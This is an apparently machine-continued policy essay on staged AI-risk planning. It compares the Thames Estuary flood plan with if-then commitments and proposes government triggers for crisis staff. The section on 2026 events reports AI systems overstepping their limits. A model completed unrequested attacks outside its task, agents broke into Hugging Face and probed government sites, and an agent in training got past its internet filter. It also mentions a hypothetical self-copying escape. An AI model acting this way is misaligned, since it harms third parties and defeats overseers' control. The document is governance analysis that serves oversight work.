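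Suppose the government's crisis staff need a year of training after the trigger fires. Analysts test this plan against 160 futures, in which AI arrives at the end of any of the 20 years from 2028 to 2047, the government gets 3, 6, 12 or 24 months' warning, and a hostile state either steals a system or doesn't. The staff are late in all 80 futures with three or six months' warning and in none of the others, so the year of arrival makes no difference. Officials can therefore set aside their argument about the date and work on shortening the training. If they train the instructors and a core team in advance, so that the rest need only five months, the staff are late in 40 futures instead of 80.

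The method postpones estimating probabilities. Once the officials know that they fail when warning is short, they can ask how likely short warning would have to be to justify the cost of the core team. That is easier than estimating how likely every future is, and people with very different AI timelines may give the same answer.

Those 80 failures don't imply a 50% chance of failure, because the share depends on which warning times the analysts chose. This is the slicing problem again: if they had added one month and two months to their four warning times, the share would have risen to two-thirds. The computer also finds failures only among the futures that somebody thought to include.

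Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance needs this kind of testing. He writes that plans that depend on an accurate forecast end either in gridlock, because the parties can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence. He thinks the leading companies' safety policies work well for deciding whether one company should release one model, but poorly for handling problems that spread from one field or company to another. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so no one is sure how serious the danger is.

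### The Thames Estuary plan

London has run a staged plan for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that opened in 1984, protects the city from surges of seawater. In 2002 officials began to plan its future up to 2100, without knowing how far the sea would rise. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property.

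The planners used a best estimate and a worst case for different purposes. Their central scenario had extreme water levels rising by 90 centimetres by 2100, and they used it for the detailed comparison of costs and benefits. Their extreme scenario, called High++, was initially a rise of 4.2 metres. They used it to decide how large a rise their options had to cover and to find the point at which the plan would fail. They didn't build for it, so when new modelling lowered the extreme to 2.7 metres, the change cost them very little.

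Four options for the end of the century cover this range: improving the existing barrier, adding areas where floodwater can collect, building a new barrier downstream, or building one with locks that can close on ordinary high tides. All four begin with the same work on the existing defences, so the planners could start without choosing between them. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for each improvement, which has to be complete before the threshold is reached.

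| Improvement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| First raising of the downstream defences | The water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend |
| New or improved barrier, and second raising of the downstream defences | The same measure exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier |
| Raising of the upstream defences | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average |

These are deadlines for finishing, so the decision has to come earlier by the lead time, as in Mosca's inequality. The agency allows 30 years between choosing a barrier option and having it in operation. If the relevant water level rose by one centimetre a year (an illustrative rate), the planners would have to decide when it reached 6.2 metres, or 5.9 metres if it rose by two centimetres a year. Since nobody knows the rate in advance, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) sets a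 decision point that allows for uncertainty.

The Environment Agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises the first full update, which shortened the time available almost everywhere. The upstream defences now need to be ready by 2050 instead of 2065. The deadline for choosing a barrier option moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency also raised its allowance for planning the downstream work from five years to between 10 and 15. It made this last change because the planners had underestimated how long the work takes to organise, not because of the sea. Organisations made the same mistake with MD5 and SHA-1.

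AI planners can also use two scenarios and subtract lead times, but they don't have the conditions that flood planners work under. In flood planning, a tide gauge gives a reading that nobody disputes, the water rises by centimetres over years, and a public agency maintains the plan, even if it relies on landowners and councils to carry out much of it.

### Triggers for AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Staging doesn't remove the dilemma, but it lets a government require stronger evidence for larger measures. For example, a suggestive test result might be enough to hire ten people, but it shouldn't be enough to take over a power station.

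Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considers it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so it calls for an "anytime" approach, in which the company prepares safeguards that it could switch on at short notice. The paper concentrates on methods that developers can easily add to current training, and accepts rougher results than theoretical work might give, because that work may not be ready in time.

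Shah and colleagues rely on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI won't jump far ahead in one step while computing power and research effort increase gradually. If that holds, developers can test each generation of models before they build the next and discover wrong assumptions while the consequences are still small. Shah and colleagues caution that continuity doesn't guarantee developers a given amount of time. Suppose a dangerous capability is two generations away. If each generation takes six months, the developer has a year. If AI speeds up research fourfold, the developer has three months, and the government may learn of the capability later than the developer does. Shah and colleagues expect that AI may then have to do more of the safety work.

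Most large developers have written their triggers as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky set out the basic form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are missing.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose two triggers for governments to revise any plan that assumes long timelines. The first is that AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the second is that they have substantially automated more than half of AI research. The researchers want these events to start a reassessment, and they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, they note, and policy didn't change dramatically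 after any of them. They think people always dispute what a threshold means when it is reached.

That history can support the opposite conclusion. If officials reassess after every milestone and never act, one remedy is to decide beforehand what they will do, at least for cheap and reversible measures. A fixed response makes more sense for hiring than for emergency powers, which depend too much on context to settle in advance.

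The Thames calculation shows how early an AI trigger may have to be set. If the government wants trained crisis staff in place by the time AI can do two-week software projects (about 80 hours of work), and training takes a year, it has to start a year before AI reaches that point. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year, so the trigger has to be 10 hours (80 ÷ 8). The trigger is under five hours if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and about 22 hours if it doubles every 196 days. In the spring of 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so on two of the three trends the time to start training has passed and staging no longer suits this measure. The comparison is rough, because METR's figure is for success half the time on tasks that are tidier than real projects. But a planner who waited until AI could do two-week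 projects before starting the year of training would be late on every trend.

### What happened at the thresholds in 2026

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known set of if-then commitments, in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

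The new condition releases Anthropic from its promise to pause in close races, where the promise matters most. The argument for the condition is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Mengesha had described the companies' policies as containing firm commitments to halt, but that description no longer fits Anthropic's. He had also noticed an earlier step in this direction, a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

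OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and, above it, Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity at launch for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests to selected organisations.

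"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger because nobody has to prove the danger first. It gave OpenAI time to tighten its own controls. Outsiders had 25 days between that statement and the designation, and about seven months between High and Critical. Neither is long enough to train the government's crisis staff. Independent findings became public even later, on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, in The Next Web, reported that the British government's testers had run Astra in a simulation without OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

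OpenAI restricted Astra's release because it had reached the Critical level, but paused work because of accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

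A few days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This was the closest thing to a trigger that worked, because the company acted on test results before the public had the model.

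Anthropic also stopped some work, despite its weaker promise. After its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

The written commitments were a poor guide to what the companies did. Both companies did stop work, at some cost, when something had visibly gone wrong, but that offers little reassurance to a planner who wants them to act before an accident.

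### How staging fails

A staged plan can fail in at least four ways, and a planner can usually see each of them coming.

| Failure | Sign of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can measure the trigger | Experts look at the same evidence and disagree about whether AI has passed the threshold | "More than half of AI research automated" |
| Warning is shorter than lead time | Subtracting the lead time gives a starting date in the past | A year's training that starts when AI can already do two-week projects |
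| Someone renegotiates the threshold | Those who would pay for the response can also rewrite the rule | Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it dropped before having to keep it |
| No one has authority to act | The plan names an event but no person, budget or legal power | A trigger that requires foreign companies to stop |

RAND's second trigger illustrates the measurement problem. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had helped make these ratings. By the first measure, AI passed 50% some time ago, while by the second it was about halfway to 50%. A government that used this trigger without choosing a measure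 would have to argue about the definition during the emergency. RAND's other trigger involves a project of several weeks, but METR can't reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours.

In the worked example with the larger stakes and a 10% chance of fast progress, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss as long as the trigger works more than about 30% of the time. This assumes that if the trigger fails, the staged plan loses 700 units, the same as the middle plan. When the stakes are high, officials can therefore justify staging even with a mediocre trigger.

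False alarms also cause losses. Suppose the government loses 30 units when the trigger fires by mistake, the same as it would have lost with the emergency programme. A false alarm in one of every five middling or slow futures then adds about 3.3 units to the expected loss, while missing fast progress one time in five adds 2.4. False alarms add slightly more, even though each miss does much more damage, because middling and slow progress are together nine times as likely as fast progress. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage the plan's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, effects that these figures leave out.

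He also explains why companies resist fixed triggers. A company that publishes exactly what it will do gives up bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and it takes on the disadvantages of slowing down while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups whose members don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing enough to avoid it, even when all of them would prefer to cooperate.

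Mengesha's remedy is a public registry. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file what they would do in a set of scenarios, along with their thresholds for acting and the resources they had committed. A public authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the filings. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own thresholds were met. The bonds are the most useful part of the proposal, because they make it expensive to rewrite a promise at the last minute. Companies have more reason to oppose them than any other part, but Mengesha thinks publishing the plans would help even without bonds.

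A government can at least write its own triggers properly. If it has cut the remaining training time for crisis staff to five months, and the time horizon doubles every four months, it should call them up when AI can do tasks of about 34 hours, or roughly four working days:

> *Trigger for the crisis staff, December 2026.* Each month the government's testing institute sets new, private software projects that would take an expert four working days. If any AI system completes half of them without help, the head of the crisis office calls up the remaining staff within a week, using money that parliament has already approved. Ministers can cancel the call-up only if they publish their reasons. The institute recalculates the four-day figure every three months.

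This trigger can take effect without a rival state's cooperation or a new law passed at the time. Its weakness is that the institute can test only the systems that companies let it use, and a company may run its best model privately for months before anyone outside sees it. The government should negotiate now for access before release, while the companies still have something to gain from agreeing, and set the trigger lower until they agree.
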